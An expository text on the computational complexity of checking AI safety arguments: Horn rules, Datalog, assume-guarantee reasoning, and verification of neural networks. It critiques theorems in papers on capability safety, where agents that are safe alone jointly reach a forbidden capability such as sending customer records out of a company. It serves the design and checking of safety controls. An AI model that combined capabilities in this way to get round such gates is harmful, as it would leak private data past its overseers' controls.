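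Dantsin and colleagues show that deciding what follows from a set of Horn rules is P-complete. They do this by describing the run of any polynomial-time program in Horn rules, much as Cook described such runs in clauses. Rules with two conditions are enough for this. If every rule has only one condition, checking a claim means finding out whether a chain of rules leads to it from a premise.

### "The mail tool is off or the gate is on"

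Suppose the company can switch the gate off, so G describes only what the gate does while it is on. Let X stand for "the mail tool is off" and Y for "the gate is on". The administrators guarantee "X or Y" without saying which, and this becomes a new premise. Two rules now lead to SM: X implies SM, because a mail tool that is off sends nothing, and Y, G and M together imply SM.

On this version, the counter algorithm stops without deriving S, although S does follow. It derives SW as before, but then its agenda is empty, because one rule for SM still lacks X and the other still lacks Y. The program can prove S by case-splitting, which here means running the algorithm once assuming X and once assuming Y. Both runs derive S, and at least one of the two assumptions is true, so S follows.

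"X or Y" cannot be rewritten as Horn rules about the same two statements. Chen (2006), in *A Rendezvous of Logic, Complexity, and Algebra*, gives a short proof based on combining two assignments with "and", so that a statement is true in the combination exactly when it is true in both. If two assignments obey a Horn rule, so does their combination. When a condition is false in either assignment, it is false in the combination, which therefore satisfies the rule. When all the conditions are true in both, the conclusion is true in both and so in the combination. "X or Y" lacks this property, because it holds when only X is true and when only Y is true, but combining these two assignments makes both statements false. Conversely, *Graph Homomorphisms and Universal Algebra* (2026) proves that every constraint with this property has a Horn form.

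The proof can avoid the split in this example by assuming that the claim is false. Suppose a record leaves the company. It did not leave by the web, and mail is the only other way out, so it left by mail. Then the mail tool was on, so the gate was on too and would have refused the message. Each step has only one possible outcome. Van Gelder's version of the counter algorithm can find this proof because it counts the remaining statements in each clause and handles denials as well as facts. The argument is in effect Horn, with "a record leaves by mail" and "the mail tool is on" as the basic statements instead of their opposites.

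A second alternative makes Van Gelder's algorithm stall as well. Suppose the administrators replace W with "the web tool is off or its upload filter is on", either of which gives SW. Assuming that a record leaves then shows only that it left by mail or by the web, so the program has to pick a case. One split is enough here, since each route leads to a contradiction. The program could also avoid the split by proving SM and SW separately, which is a good reason for authors to write down their intermediate claims.

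With k alternatives and otherwise only Horn rules, a program needs at most 2^k runs of the counter algorithm, or 1,024 for ten alternatives. Each further alternative can double the number. Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published a procedure in 1962 that alternates between fast derivation and case-splitting, and most modern SAT solvers descend from it. Van Gelder notes that fast derivation helps such a procedure avoid unnecessary guesses.

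### Schaefer's theorem

"X or Y" belongs to a different easy fragment, in which every clause joins at most two statements or denials of statements. Garg describes the linear-time method in *A Systematic Approach to Algorithms*. Each clause "X or Y" becomes two arrows, one from "not X" to Y and one from "not Y" to X, where an arrow means "implies". The clauses contradict one another exactly when, for some statement, one path of arrows leads from the statement to its denial and another leads back.

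This fragment excludes the rule "G and M give SM", which involves three statements. Chen's test for the fragment combines three assignments by majority vote. The rule holds when only G is true, when only M is true, and when G, M and SM are all true. But the majority vote of these three assignments makes G and M true and SM false, which breaks the rule.

So each kind of premise is easy to check on its own. In 1978 Thomas Schaefer settled what happens for every such choice of permitted premises. An author fixes a finite list of constraint types, such as "two conditions and one conclusion", and may then apply them to any statements, as often as needed. *A Topological Version of Schaefer's Dichotomy Theorem* (2023) lists the six cases in which a program can decide in polynomial time whether all the constraints can hold together:

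1. Making every statement false satisfies every type.
2. Making every statement true satisfies every type.
3. Every type is a Horn constraint.
4. Every type is a reversed Horn constraint, which has at most one condition but may have several alternative conclusions.
5. Every type consists of clauses with at most two statements or denials.
6. Every type is a parity constraint, such as "exactly one of the two controllers is in command" or "an even number of these four switches are on".

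For every other list the problem is NP-complete. The first two cases don't help with safety arguments, because a checker has to set some facts to true and the claim to false, which leaves only the last four cases. A list that contains both "G and M give SM" and "X or Y" fits none of them, so allowing both types freely makes the problem as hard as SAT. But the theorem describes only the hardest arrangements of the permitted types, and an argument with two alternatives among hundreds of Horn rules is still easy to check.

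In *The Complexity of Satisfiability Problems*, Allender, Bauland and colleagues divide the easy cases further. Checking Horn constraints is P-complete, while checking two-statement clauses or parity constraints belongs to classes that are probably smaller than P. Computer scientists expect parallel computers to speed up those two kinds of checking much more than Horn checking.

Chen uses the Horn fragment to answer a harder kind of question as well. Suppose staff control thirty switches, and Horn rules say which combinations of switches and other settings are allowed. A developer wants to know whether, for each of the roughly one billion switch positions, some choice of the other settings obeys all the rules. Chen proves that checking 31 positions is enough: the one with all switches on, and the thirty with exactly one switch off. For instance, if the first two switches are both off, the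 developer can use "and", as before, to combine a solution for only the first switch off with a solution for only the second off.

### Datalog

In Horn rules about single statements, the author has to write a separate rule for each pair of components. Datalog adds variables. Two rules are enough to trace data through any system:

- If x sends to y, then data can get from x to y.
- If data can get from x to y, and y sends to z, then data can get from x to z.

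The facts are a finite list of connections, such as "the language model sends to the mail tool". A program can fill in the variables in every possible way and run the counter algorithm on the result. With 500 components, the second rule has 500³ instances, or 125 million.

The checking time therefore depends on which part of the argument grows. If the rules stay the same and only the list of facts grows, the time is polynomial. Long rules take much longer to check. With only 50 components, a rule about ten of them at once has 50^10 instances, or about 10^17. Dantsin and colleagues classify Datalog as P-complete when only the facts vary and EXPTIME-complete when the rules vary. EXPTIME is the class of problems that take at most exponential time, and its complete problems provably have no polynomial-time method. A company that fixes a small set of rules for all its systems, and changes only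 the list of components, avoids the exponential growth.

Datalog does not allow functions, such as "the number after x". With that function, four Horn rules define addition and multiplication of whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no program can decide which equations built from these operations have solutions, so no program can decide, for every such set of rules, what follows from it. Morak (2014), in *The Impact of Disjunction on Reasoning under Existential Rules*, notes that even a single rule that introduces unnamed objects, such as "every alarm has some engineer assigned to it", can also make the problem undecidable.

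*Disjunctive Datalog with Existential Quantifiers* (2012) considers guarded rules, in which one condition mentions all the variables. Allowing "or" in the conclusions of these rules raises the complexity of reasoning from P-complete to coNP-complete, even when the rules are fixed and only the facts vary.

Exceptions can be cheaper. A rule may state that the gate refuses a message with a record unless the legal department has approved it. The program first derives all the approvals and then treats every other message as unapproved. This works if the author can arrange the statements in layers, so that each exception depends only on lower layers, and Dantsin and colleagues show that the cost then stays in the same classes. It fails for a pair of rules such as "server A handles the mail unless server B does" and "server B handles it unless server A does". These rules have two equally good solutions,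 and finding what holds in every solution is coNP-complete in the facts. (Answer set programming is a programming method built on such rules.)

"Unless" here means "unless the program can derive it", so a missing record counts as a "no". For approvals this errs on the safe side, because the gate refuses a message whose approval is missing. But under a rule that a tool is safe unless someone has reported a fault, a faulty tool counts as safe when the report is missing. Similarly, if the program derives no path from the customer database to an outside address, this shows only that the listed connections contain none. The person who compiled the list has in effect assumed premise C.

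### Unknown objects, time and numbers

Datalog needs a complete list of objects. In 1928 Paul Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel described a larger fragment that doesn't need one. Its statements may use "or", but not functions. The checker adds the denial of the claim to the premises, and in each of the resulting statements, all uses of "some" must come before any use of "every". The premise "every log entry has a later one" breaks this condition, and it forced the counterexample in the earlier log example to be infinite.

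Any counterexample to an argument in the Bernays–Schönfinkel class can be reduced to the objects that the argument names or that a "some" refers to. It remains a counterexample because all the remaining claims are about every object, and such claims stay true when there are fewer objects. If the argument refers to ten such objects, a program has to search only for counterexamples with ten objects or fewer. The search always ends, but it may take very long, because a relation between k objects chosen from ten has 10^k possible entries. The problem is complete for NEXPTIME, which is like NP except that the certificates may be exponentially long.

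Linear temporal logic describes an endless sequence of steps, using words such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". In *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic*, Bauland, Schneider and colleagues recall Sistla and Clarke's 1985 result that deciding whether such statements can all be true is NP-complete if they use only "always" and "eventually", but PSPACE-complete if they also use "next". *On Deciding the Data Complexity of Answering Linear Monadic Datalog Queries* (2025) proves that adding temporal words to Datalog raises its data complexity, which measures how the difficulty of answering a fixed query grows with the number of facts, from P-complete to PSPACE-complete. The problem is only as hard as finding a path through a network if each rule uses at most one derived condition.

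SMT solvers also accept linear arithmetic, which allows adding unknowns and multiplying them by constants, but not by one another. Checking whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution takes polynomial time if the unknowns may be fractions. If they must be whole numbers, or if inequalities may be joined with "or", the problem is NP-complete.

The table compares the fragments, roughly from weakest to strongest, although the first two overlap and the last two add different things:

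| Fragment | Cost of checking | A claim it can express | A claim it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horn rules | Linear | If the gate refuses records and all mail passes through it, no record leaves by mail | The mail tool is off or the gate is on, with "off" and "on" as the basic statements |
| Two-statement clauses | Linear | The mail tool is off or the gate is on | If the gate refuses records and all mail passes through it, no record leaves by mail |
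| Datalog | Polynomial in the facts, exponential in the rules | Data that reaches a component also reaches everything it sends to | Each agent runs on machine 1 or machine 2 |
| Bernays–Schönfinkel class | NEXPTIME-complete | No two agents hold the same key, however many agents there are | Every log entry has a later one |
| Linear temporal logic | Up to PSPACE-complete | Every shutdown order eventually takes effect | At every moment, it is still possible to shut the system down |
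| Linear arithmetic | Polynomial to NP-complete | Three delays add up to at most 500 milliseconds | The product of two unknown failure rates is below one in a million |

Linear temporal logic can't express the shutdown claim in the temporal row because it describes only one course of events at a time. Saying that a shutdown is possible, even if nobody ever orders one, requires comparing different courses that events could take from the same moment.

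### "Large, but simple"

Rushby's view that safety arguments are "large, but simple" rests partly on an experiment with a small published example by Michael Holloway. The example is an argument that a control system is safe because its developers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced each of its three hazards. Rushby wrote the argument in the language of the proof assistant PVS, which checked it in seconds. PVS also listed the premises the proof had used, including every point at which a reviewer had to accept a document as good enough. Rushby concluded that authors need the quantifier "every", sets and arithmetic to state such arguments, but that automatic checking has to cover only the part without quantifiers ("every" and "some"), which SMT solvers handle well.

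The main steps of this example fit the Horn pattern. "Eliminated or reduced" is an "or" among conditions, and the argument's author knows which of the two applies to each hazard. This supports Rushby's view for arguments that go through a list of hazards. But the experiment covered only one tutorial example and one way of arguing. The consultancy Adelard had identified eight ways of arguing, and Rushby did not know whether all of them would be as easy to formalise. He also admitted that the size and variety of the arguments unsettled him, even in tutorial examples. The lower levels of a safety case depend on details of the design and need other tools, such as model checkers, which explore a system's possible states.

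Some ordinary safety claims, such as "all hazards have been found", lose part of their meaning when written as Horn rules. In Rushby's version, a rule states that if the hazard analysis is good, the hazards are exactly H1, H2 and H3. Rushby deliberately leaves people to judge the analysis, because there is no objective list of potential hazards to check it against. A plain Horn version would keep only the rule that the system is safe if H1, H2 and H3 are under control. If an engineer then discovers a fourth hazard and adds it as a fact, the program still derives that the system is safe, because adding facts to Horn rules can never remove a conclusion. In Rushby's version, the new fact contradicts the statement that there are exactly three hazards, and a consistency check would reveal the contradiction.

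Replacing alternatives with a single premise similarly removes their content from the argument. To keep the office argument in Horn form, an author could replace "the mail tool is off or the gate is on" with "mail is protected". The argument becomes fast to check again, but a reviewer, rather than the program, has to check that each alternative keeps records inside. If the author writes "the gate is on" instead, the premise will be false whenever the administrators switch off both the mail tool and the gate, even though no record can then leave by mail.

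Horn rules lose all information about probability, because they treat a premise that is 95% likely just like one that is certain. Linear arithmetic recovers some of this. It can add the probabilities that each premise fails, as in the earlier bound for the office assistant, which holds even if the failures are connected. It can multiply the failure rates of two safeguards only if at least one rate is known and the safeguards are assumed to fail independently. In Rushby's example, engineers estimate the probability of a hazard by fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The program only checks that their estimate does not exceed the limit of one in a million per year.

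Claims about unlimited time must either be proved in a stronger logic than Datalog or be weakened. Suppose an author writes a rule that if the gate is on at one step and nobody switches it off, it is on at the next step. Given a list of 1,000 steps, Datalog can derive that the gate is on at each of them, provided nobody switches it off, but it derives nothing about step 1,001. "The system eventually shuts down" is harder to handle because no finite record of steps can refute it. Datalog can express a deadline, such as a shutdown within 50 steps, and this is usually the better safety claim because an eventual shutdown may come too late.

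## Theorems on combining safe components

Testing each agent or tool separately takes less work than testing them all together, so developers would like to conclude that a system is safe because every part of it is. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses Horn rules to show that this does not follow. Its counterexample is small and correct. Several of its other theorems, about how hard it is to check combinations, are false, and the checking is mostly easier than they state. Older work on verifying hardware and software gives conditions under which claims about the parts do imply a claim about the whole.

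### Safe alone, unsafe together

Spera describes an AI system by its capabilities, such as reading a database or sending a message, and by rules that state which capabilities together make another one available. In the running example, a travel assistant needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight. The developer declares some capabilities forbidden. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure, which is the set plus everything the rules make available from it, contains no forbidden capability. The counter algorithm can check this in linear time.

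The counterexample has three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, of which only f is forbidden. Its single rule is that u1 and u2 together give f. In an office, u1 might be access to customer records, u2 access to outside addresses, and f the ability to send records out. One agent has u1 and another has u2.

| Starting capabilities | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | u1 | yes |
| u2 | u2 | yes |
| u1 and u2 | u1, u2 and f | no |

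If every rule has a single condition, two agents that cannot reach f separately cannot reach it together. Each capability in the closure then follows from one starting capability through a chain of rules. If two agents together reach f, the chain to f starts from a capability that one of them holds, so that agent could reach f alone. A diagram whose arrows each run from one capability to another therefore cannot show the danger without an extra point for "u1 and u2".

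Spera presents this as the first formal proof that safety is non-compositional when capabilities have joint requirements. Computer security has a related result from 1987, when Daryl McCullough showed that two systems that each satisfy a definition of confidentiality can violate it when connected.

The theorem shows that two agents may be able to reach f together even if neither can reach it alone. Spera concludes more broadly that any design which relies only on guarantees about components is "structurally incomplete", but whether that is true depends on the guarantee. If the company bans u1 for every agent, it can check each agent separately, and every combination of agents that pass is safe. With many rules, the company can still check agents one at a time if it bans at least one member of every minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe when any one member is removed.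 These bans make the system less useful, since an agent that would have used customer records harmlessly loses access to them too.

The model also pools all the agents' capabilities, although two agents that cannot exchange messages cannot combine theirs. A developer can correct this by adding "a channel connects them" to the rule as a third condition. The model also treats capabilities as permanent, a restriction that, according to Spera, reduces planning from PSPACE to polynomial time. If the company withdraws an agent's web access as soon as the agent opens a customer file, the agent never has web access and the file at the same time. The closure still contains both, so the program reports a danger that does not exist.

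### How common joint requirements are

Spera examined 900 sequences of tool calls from two public benchmarks, 500 from ToolBench and 400 from TaskBench, to find out how often real tasks have joint requirements. At least one joint requirement appeared in 42.6% of the sequences (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was about 47% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

For ToolBench, a program inferred the requirements, recording a joint requirement when a capability appeared that no chain of one-condition rules could explain. Two people also labelled 50 of the sequences by hand, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This measures how well the two people agreed with each other, not the program's accuracy. For TaskBench, the labels came from the benchmark's own graphs of which tool needs which. The latest version of the paper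 also names AgentBench and Gorilla as benchmarks, but has results only for ToolBench and TaskBench.

The measurement supports the view that one-condition arrows misdescribe many tasks. It does not show how often a combination is dangerous, because most joint requirements are harmless, such as needing both a price and a visa check. Spera also found that a planner with a fixed order of steps called a tool too early in 38.2% of the sequences that had joint requirements and parallel steps finishing at different times. These planning errors need not harm anyone. The closure-based planner made none, which was guaranteed because it waits for every condition by definition.

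More direct evidence of danger comes from *Unsafe Only in Combination* (2026), which turns existing security tests for agents into matched variants with and without particular capabilities. These variants are designed to detect cases where untrusted content, private data and a channel to the outside pose more risk together than the sum of their separate risks. A shield based on such combinations cut the rate of successful attacks from 27.03% to 1.18%.

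Spera works at a company called Minerva CQ, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* mentions a provisional patent on its methods. A companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026), applies the framework to customer-service AI and includes revenue projections. Anyone can check the proofs, but the 42.6% figure depends on labels from a single team with a commercial interest, and nobody else has reproduced it yet.

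### The same framework in Datalog

Spera (2026) proves in *Capability Safety as Datalog* that the framework is equivalent to Datalog without variables. Each capability v becomes the statement "the system has v", and each rule about capabilities becomes a Horn rule about these statements. The translation works in both directions and preserves closures, safe sets and minimal unsafe sets. A Datalog program without variables is just a set of Horn rules, so the translation is close to a change of notation. Spera concedes that the connection is classical and sees its benefit in making methods from database research available.

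One of these methods updates a set of conclusions after a change instead of deriving them all again, which is useful for a system that gains tools every week. When the company adds a tool, the program revises only the conclusions that depend on the new rules. If a new rule is still missing a condition, the program only has to check that rule's conditions.

Spera also claims to prove that the saving over full recomputation can grow without limit, but the supporting example fails. In the example, full recomputation includes calculating how much each of n further capabilities would add to the closure. But all n are already in the closure, and the paper's definition excludes such capabilities from that calculation.

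Another theorem in the paper states that in every program of this kind, safety fails to combine. Its proof gives only one program, which again has the rule that two conditions together give a forbidden result. Safety does combine in programs that have only one-condition rules, and in programs whose joint requirements lead only to harmless results.

An appendix applies the framework to twelve capabilities, c1 to c12, of a telecom company's agents. The billing agent has c1 to c5, and the payment agent has c1, c2 and c10. A security standard for card payments forbids c12, and under one rule, c3 and c10 together give c12. Spera calls each agent safe alone and the pair unsafe, but the payment agent is already unsafe alone. Another rule in the same appendix derives c3 from c1, so the payment agent can reach c12 from c1 and c10. The counter algorithm would have found this in a few steps. The paper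 also attributes the 42.6% to sessions of this telecom deployment, whereas *Safety is Non-Compositional* attributes it to the two benchmarks.

### Errors in the complexity theorems

The latest version of *Safety is Non-Compositional* states that deciding whether a given set of capabilities is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete. But a program can decide this in polynomial time, so the statement can be true only if P = NP. The program checks that the closure of the set contains a forbidden capability, and that removing any single member leaves a set whose closure contains none. For a set of 20 capabilities, this means computing 21 closures. Checking single removals is enough because removing more members never enlarges the closure.

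Spera's proof starts from a mistaken assumption. It translates another problem into this one and cites that other problem as coNP-complete. The other problem is to decide whether a given set shares a member with every set on a list, and would no longer do so if any one of its members were removed. A program can decide this by the same kind of one-at-a-time removal.

The correct result was already known. Eiter and Makino (2003), in *Generating all Abductive Explanations for Queries on Propositional Horn Theories*, study "explanations", minimal sets of facts that imply an observation under given Horn rules. If the observation is "the system has a forbidden capability", an explanation is a minimal unsafe set. They note that checking a proposed explanation takes polynomial time. *Capability Safety as Datalog* nevertheless repeats the coNP claim.

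A second theorem concerns the closure gain, the number of capabilities that an addition brings into the closure. Spera claims that this gain is submodular, meaning that an addition never brings in more capabilities when the system already has more. The three-point example refutes this. Starting from nothing, adding either u1 or u2 alone gives a gain of 1. Once the system has u1, adding u2 gives a gain of 2, because f also enters the closure. The claim conflicts with the paper's central result, since joint requirements let a combination add more capabilities than its parts add separately. The proof applies a theorem about rank functions to the size of the closure, which is not a rank function in the required sense.

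Spera uses submodularity to derive a guarantee that a greedy method, which always adds the capability with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. The guarantee can fail when capabilities unlock others only in combination. Suppose a developer may add two capabilities. Together, u1 and u2 unlock 100 others, but neither unlocks anything alone, while w1 and w2 each unlock a different one. The greedy method picks w1 and w2, for a total gain of 4 including the two added capabilities. This is about 4% of the 102 that u1 and u2 would bring.

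Third, Spera states that detecting whether there are any emergent capabilities is P-complete. These are capabilities in the closure that one-condition rules alone cannot derive. A program can check for them by running an ordinary path search along the one-condition rules from the starting capabilities, then looking for a rule whose conditions were all reached but whose conclusion was not. The conclusion of any such rule is emergent, and if there is no such rule, the closure contains only what the search reached.

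A path search is probably much easier to split among parallel computers than a P-complete problem. The attempted proof of P-completeness fails. It turns a logic circuit into rules that should produce an emergent capability exactly when the circuit's output is 1, but an "and" gate in the middle of the circuit can produce one even when the output is 0. Deciding whether the closure contains a particular capability is P-complete, however, by the result that Dantsin and colleagues give for Horn rules.

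The paper's "Safe Audit Surface" is meant to be a complete map of what an agent can safely acquire. The proof of completeness relies on a lemma that every safe first acquisition is the single missing condition of some rule. The lemma fails in the three-point example, where an agent with no capabilities can safely acquire u1 but the only rule lacks two conditions. It also fails for any capability that no rule mentions. The map also lists the capabilities with the largest gains, but this fills the gaps only if the list is long enough.

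Another theorem states that it is NP-hard to decide whether an attacker could make a safe system unsafe by adding a given number of rules. But Spera's definition lets the attacker add any rule, including one that leads directly from what the system has to f, so one rule is always enough and the answer is always yes. The problem is nontrivial only if the definition restricts which rules the attacker can add.

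### Finding unsafe combinations

Checking one proposed combination is easy, but searching for dangerous ones can be hard. The smallest unsafe set is the fewest capabilities an attacker would have to combine. Nakos, Ngo and Tsourakakis (2024), in *Targeted Least Cardinality Candidate Key for Relational Databases*, study the same problem in databases, where "the student number determines the name and the email address" is a pair of Horn rules. They look for the smallest set of attributes whose closure contains a given list of targets, an NP-hard problem.

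The safety version follows by adding a rule that all the targets together give f. The search has to exclude sets that contain f, since otherwise f alone would be the smallest unsafe set. Finding a nearly smallest set is not much easier in the worst case, because the database problem is at least as hard to approximate as set cover, which asks for the fewest given sets that together cover a collection of items. Nakos and colleagues show that a generalised version is considerably harder still, assuming a conjecture about random graphs.

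Ordinary cases are easier. The same paper formulates the search as an integer program, a list of linear inequalities with whole-number unknowns. Modern solvers should be able to manage inputs of moderate size, according to the paper. A database engine at the company RelationalAI has to handle the problem more than 4,800 times in one standard benchmark.

Listing every minimal unsafe set can be impossible because there are too many. Suppose f requires thirty permissions, and an agent can get each one from either of two tools. Choosing one tool for each permission gives a minimal unsafe set, so there are at least 2^30, or about a billion. An algorithm should therefore be judged by its running time relative to the length of the list. Eiter and Makino report that all explanations of a single fact can be found in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and output. A similar method exists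 for database keys, which are the minimal sets of attributes whose closure contains every attribute. Thuan describes an algorithm by Lucchesi and Osborn that lists all keys in time polynomial in the size of the input and the number of keys.

These guarantees allow any capability as a starting point, but agents in a deployed system start with tools, not with intermediate results such as a permission that someone has already granted. Eiter and Makino note that listing all explanations becomes coNP-hard if the explanations may use only certain facts. The developer may then have a short list of dangerous tool combinations but no fast way to confirm that it is complete.

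A team of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set, so Spera suggests computing the full list of these sets once and checking every new team against it. But one can check a team in linear time without the list, by computing a single closure of its pooled capabilities. The list is more useful for deciding which capabilities to ban.

### The assume-guarantee rule

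A closure treats a component as a collection of capabilities. A real gate or mail tool also has internal states, and its behaviour may depend on what the other parts send it. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which Jayadev Misra, Mani Chandy, Cliff Jones and others developed from the early 1980s, deals with this dependence openly. In its simplest form the rule has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If its surroundings satisfy assumption A, component 1 guarantees P.
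2. Component 2 guarantees A, whatever its surroundings do.
3. Therefore components 1 and 2 together guarantee P.

Suppose the office assistant's gate cannot read compressed attachments and lets them through. Premise G, that the gate refuses any message with a customer record, is then false. A conditional version is still true: if nothing reaches the gate in compressed form, the gate refuses any message with a record. Here A is that condition, and P is "no record leaves by mail".

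To check the first premise, an engineer runs the gate against an artificial partner that may send any uncompressed message at any time. To check the second, the engineer verifies that the mail tool unpacks every attachment before forwarding it, whatever the language model asks it to send. These two premises, together with premise M, that all mail passes through the gate, imply P. If a later version of the mail tool sends large attachments without unpacking them, the second premise fails, and the engineer knows that the gate's guarantee no longer applies.

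The two checks can cover far fewer combinations of states than checking the gate and the mail tool together. Suppose the gate has 1,000 states, the mail tool has 2,000, and describing A takes two states. The two checks then cover at most 1,000 × 2 + 2,000 × 2 = 6,000 combinations, while the gate and the mail tool together have up to two million.

The hard part is finding A. If A is "anything may arrive", the gate fails its check. If A is "no attachments ever arrive", the gate passes but the mail tool fails its check, because staff do send attachments. When P is true of the pair, an exact description of everything the mail tool can do always works as A, so the rule can prove every true claim of this kind. But that description may be as large as the mail tool, in which case the rule saves no work.

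Assume-guarantee reasoning does not certify the pair of agents in the three-point example. The agent with u1 is safe only if nobody supplies u2, and the other agent has u2, so the rule's second premise is false. Spera argues that the rule cannot prevent the failure because both agents behave correctly, but the false conclusion that the pair is safe arises only if someone checks each agent in isolation without writing down what it assumes about the rest of the system.

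### State explosion

Without a suitable assumption, a checker may have to examine the joint states. Their number multiplies with each added component, because every state of the new component can occur with every joint state of the others. Engineers call this growth state explosion. At a million states a second, a checker would finish the 10^10 joint states of the earlier ten-part system in less than three hours. Twenty parts of the same size have 10^20 joint states, and checking them would take about three million years. The closure of a capability system avoids state explosion because capabilities are permanent, so a run can add at most n of them and never has to backtrack.

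In 1977 Dexter Kozen proved that no clever search is likely to avoid the problem in general. He considered finite automata, components with finitely many states that change state in response to each event. He showed that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether, for a given list of automata that all receive the same events, some sequence of events brings them all into marked states at the same time. If the marked states would together cause an accident, this amounts to deciding whether the accident is possible.

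The problem is hard because simple components can together act as a computer's memory. A memory of 100 bits takes 100 components with three states each, for "0", "1" and "error". One more component tracks the current line of a program. Each event represents a step, such as "at line 12, cell 7 changes from 0 to 1, and the program goes to line 13". The component for cell 7 goes into its error state if it does not hold 0, and the other cells ignore the event. A sequence of events that takes the program to its last line without causing an error is a correct run of the program. Deciding whether such a sequence exists is therefore as hard as predicting what any program with that much memory will do.

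The difficulty remains even if each component is small, unless there are only a few components. Three components with n states each have n^3 joint states, which is polynomial in n. The theorem does not imply that exponential time is necessary, since nobody has shown that P and PSPACE differ.

Kozen's result also limits assume-guarantee reasoning. A set of short assumptions in a suitable form, one for each component, would be a certificate of safety that a program could verify quickly. If every safe system had such a certificate, the safety problem would be in NP, and NP would equal PSPACE, which few researchers believe. Some safe systems therefore probably have no such assumptions.

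### Components that rely on each other

In the office example, the gate relies on the mail tool, which relies on nothing, but components often rely on each other. Suppose the mail tool unpacks attachments correctly only as long as the gate sends it well-formed replies, and the gate sends well-formed replies only as long as it receives unpacked attachments. An engineer can prove each component correct by assuming that the other is.

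In ordinary logic, the rules "if the gate works, the mail tool works" and "if the mail tool works, the gate works" do not imply that either component works, because both rules hold when both components are broken. The counter algorithm has no facts to start from here, so it does not derive that either component works.

Stating the argument in terms of time steps makes it valid. Suppose both components are correct at the start, and each is correct at the next step if the other has been correct up to now. If either component ever failed, there would be a first step at which a failure occurred. Both would have been correct until then, so neither could fail at that step, which is a contradiction. Misra and Chandy used this kind of induction in 1981 for networks of processes that exchange messages.

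The induction does not work for claims that something eventually happens. Suppose the mail tool will send a report once the gate signals that it is ready, and the gate will signal once it has received the report. Both components wait forever, yet neither violates its guarantee. An "eventually" claim has no first step at which it fails, so the induction cannot derive a contradiction from one.

In 2003 Patrick Maier proved that compositional circular assume-guarantee rules cannot be both sound and complete, even for claims without "eventually". A rule is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and complete if it can prove every true claim of the kind it covers. It is compositional if it checks one component at a time.

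In a small example of the conflict, component 1 controls a switch x, component 2 controls a switch y, and the claim is that both switches are off. Component 1 always sets x to the same position as y, and component 2 always sets y to the same position as x, with no delay. Each component keeps its switch off if the other switch is off, but both switches can also be on, so a sound rule must reject this pair.

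When component 1 is combined with a partner that always keeps y off, both switches stay off, so a complete rule must accept the pair. The same holds for component 2 and a partner that always keeps x off. If the rule checks each component separately, it can accept these two pairs only if components 1 and 2 each pass their own check. It then also accepts components 1 and 2 together, which makes it unsound.

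The one-way rule avoids the conflict because the author can choose a new assumption for every pair. For component 1 and its reliable partner, the assumption is "y is off", which the partner guarantees unconditionally. Kedar Namjoshi and Richard Trefler published a sound and complete circular rule in 2000 that also lets the author add assumptions, so Maier's theorem does not cover every rule that looks circular. However, someone has to find the extra assumptions, and they may be as large as the components. In the office, the simplest remedy is to redesign the gate so that it refuses every attachment it cannot read. The gate then no longer relies on the mail tool to unpack anything, which removes the circular dependency.

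## Theorems on neural networks and on AI behaviour in general

So far the office assistant's gate has used a fixed rule to recognise customer records. Suppose the company replaces the rule with a trained neural network that scores each message, and the gate refuses every message that scores above 0.5. Premise G, that the gate refuses any message that holds a record, then becomes the claim that the network scores every such message above 0.5. Such claims about all possible inputs are hard to prove in the worst case, and for some idealised networks no program can decide them all. Several papers argue that AI systems in general cannot be verified, but some of their proofs contain errors.

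### Units that switch on and off

A simple neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, then adds up the results and a constant. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is on and outputs this sum if the sum is zero or more, and otherwise is off and outputs 0. Once a program has fixed which units are on, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so the program can check a claim about the output by solving linear inequalities, which takes polynomial time.

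Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give an example with two units. One computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the output is the first result minus the second. To prove that an input of at most 1 never gives an output above 1, a program can go through four cases:

| max(0, x) | max(0, −x) | Inputs for which this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x above 0 | x |
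| off | on | x below 0 | x |
| on | on | x = 0 | 0 |
| off | off | none | – |

The output always equals the input, so the claim is true. With n units there are up to 2^n cases. The paper's program, Reluplex, delays splitting into cases for as long as it can, and it proved several claims about aircraft networks with 300 units.

### A logical formula as a network

Katz and colleagues also set out to prove that no method avoids the difficulty in general. They proved that deciding whether a network gives a forbidden output for some allowed input is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs and forbidden outputs. Proving that no such input exists is therefore coNP-complete, like checking that an argument is valid.

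The proof turns any 3-SAT formula into a network. Each statement becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − t), where t is the number of parts of the clause that are true. For the clause "not G, or not M, or SM", t is (1 − G) + (1 − M) + SM. If G and M are 1 and SM is 0, then t and the result are both 0. Every other combination makes t at least 1 and the result exactly 1. The network adds up these results, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the input satisfies all of them. The safety property forbids that total, so it holds exactly when no input satisfies the formula.

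But a network also accepts fractions as inputs, and the published proof does not exclude them. If every input is 1/2, then t is 1.5 for every clause, and every clause counts as true even when the formula is contradictory. Katz and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding two ReLU units for each input x and requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε. At x = 1/2 both terms are 0, so 1/2 passes the test. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs the proof with a different pair of units, requiring max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) to equal 1/2. This sum is the distance between x and 1/2, so only 0 and 1 pass.

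Sälzer and Lange found a second gap. Katz and colleagues proposed the input itself as the short certificate that NP requires, but did not show that a suitable input can always be written with few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the units, which takes one bit per unit and leaves only linear inequalities to solve. The theorem is therefore true, although its original proof was incorrect.

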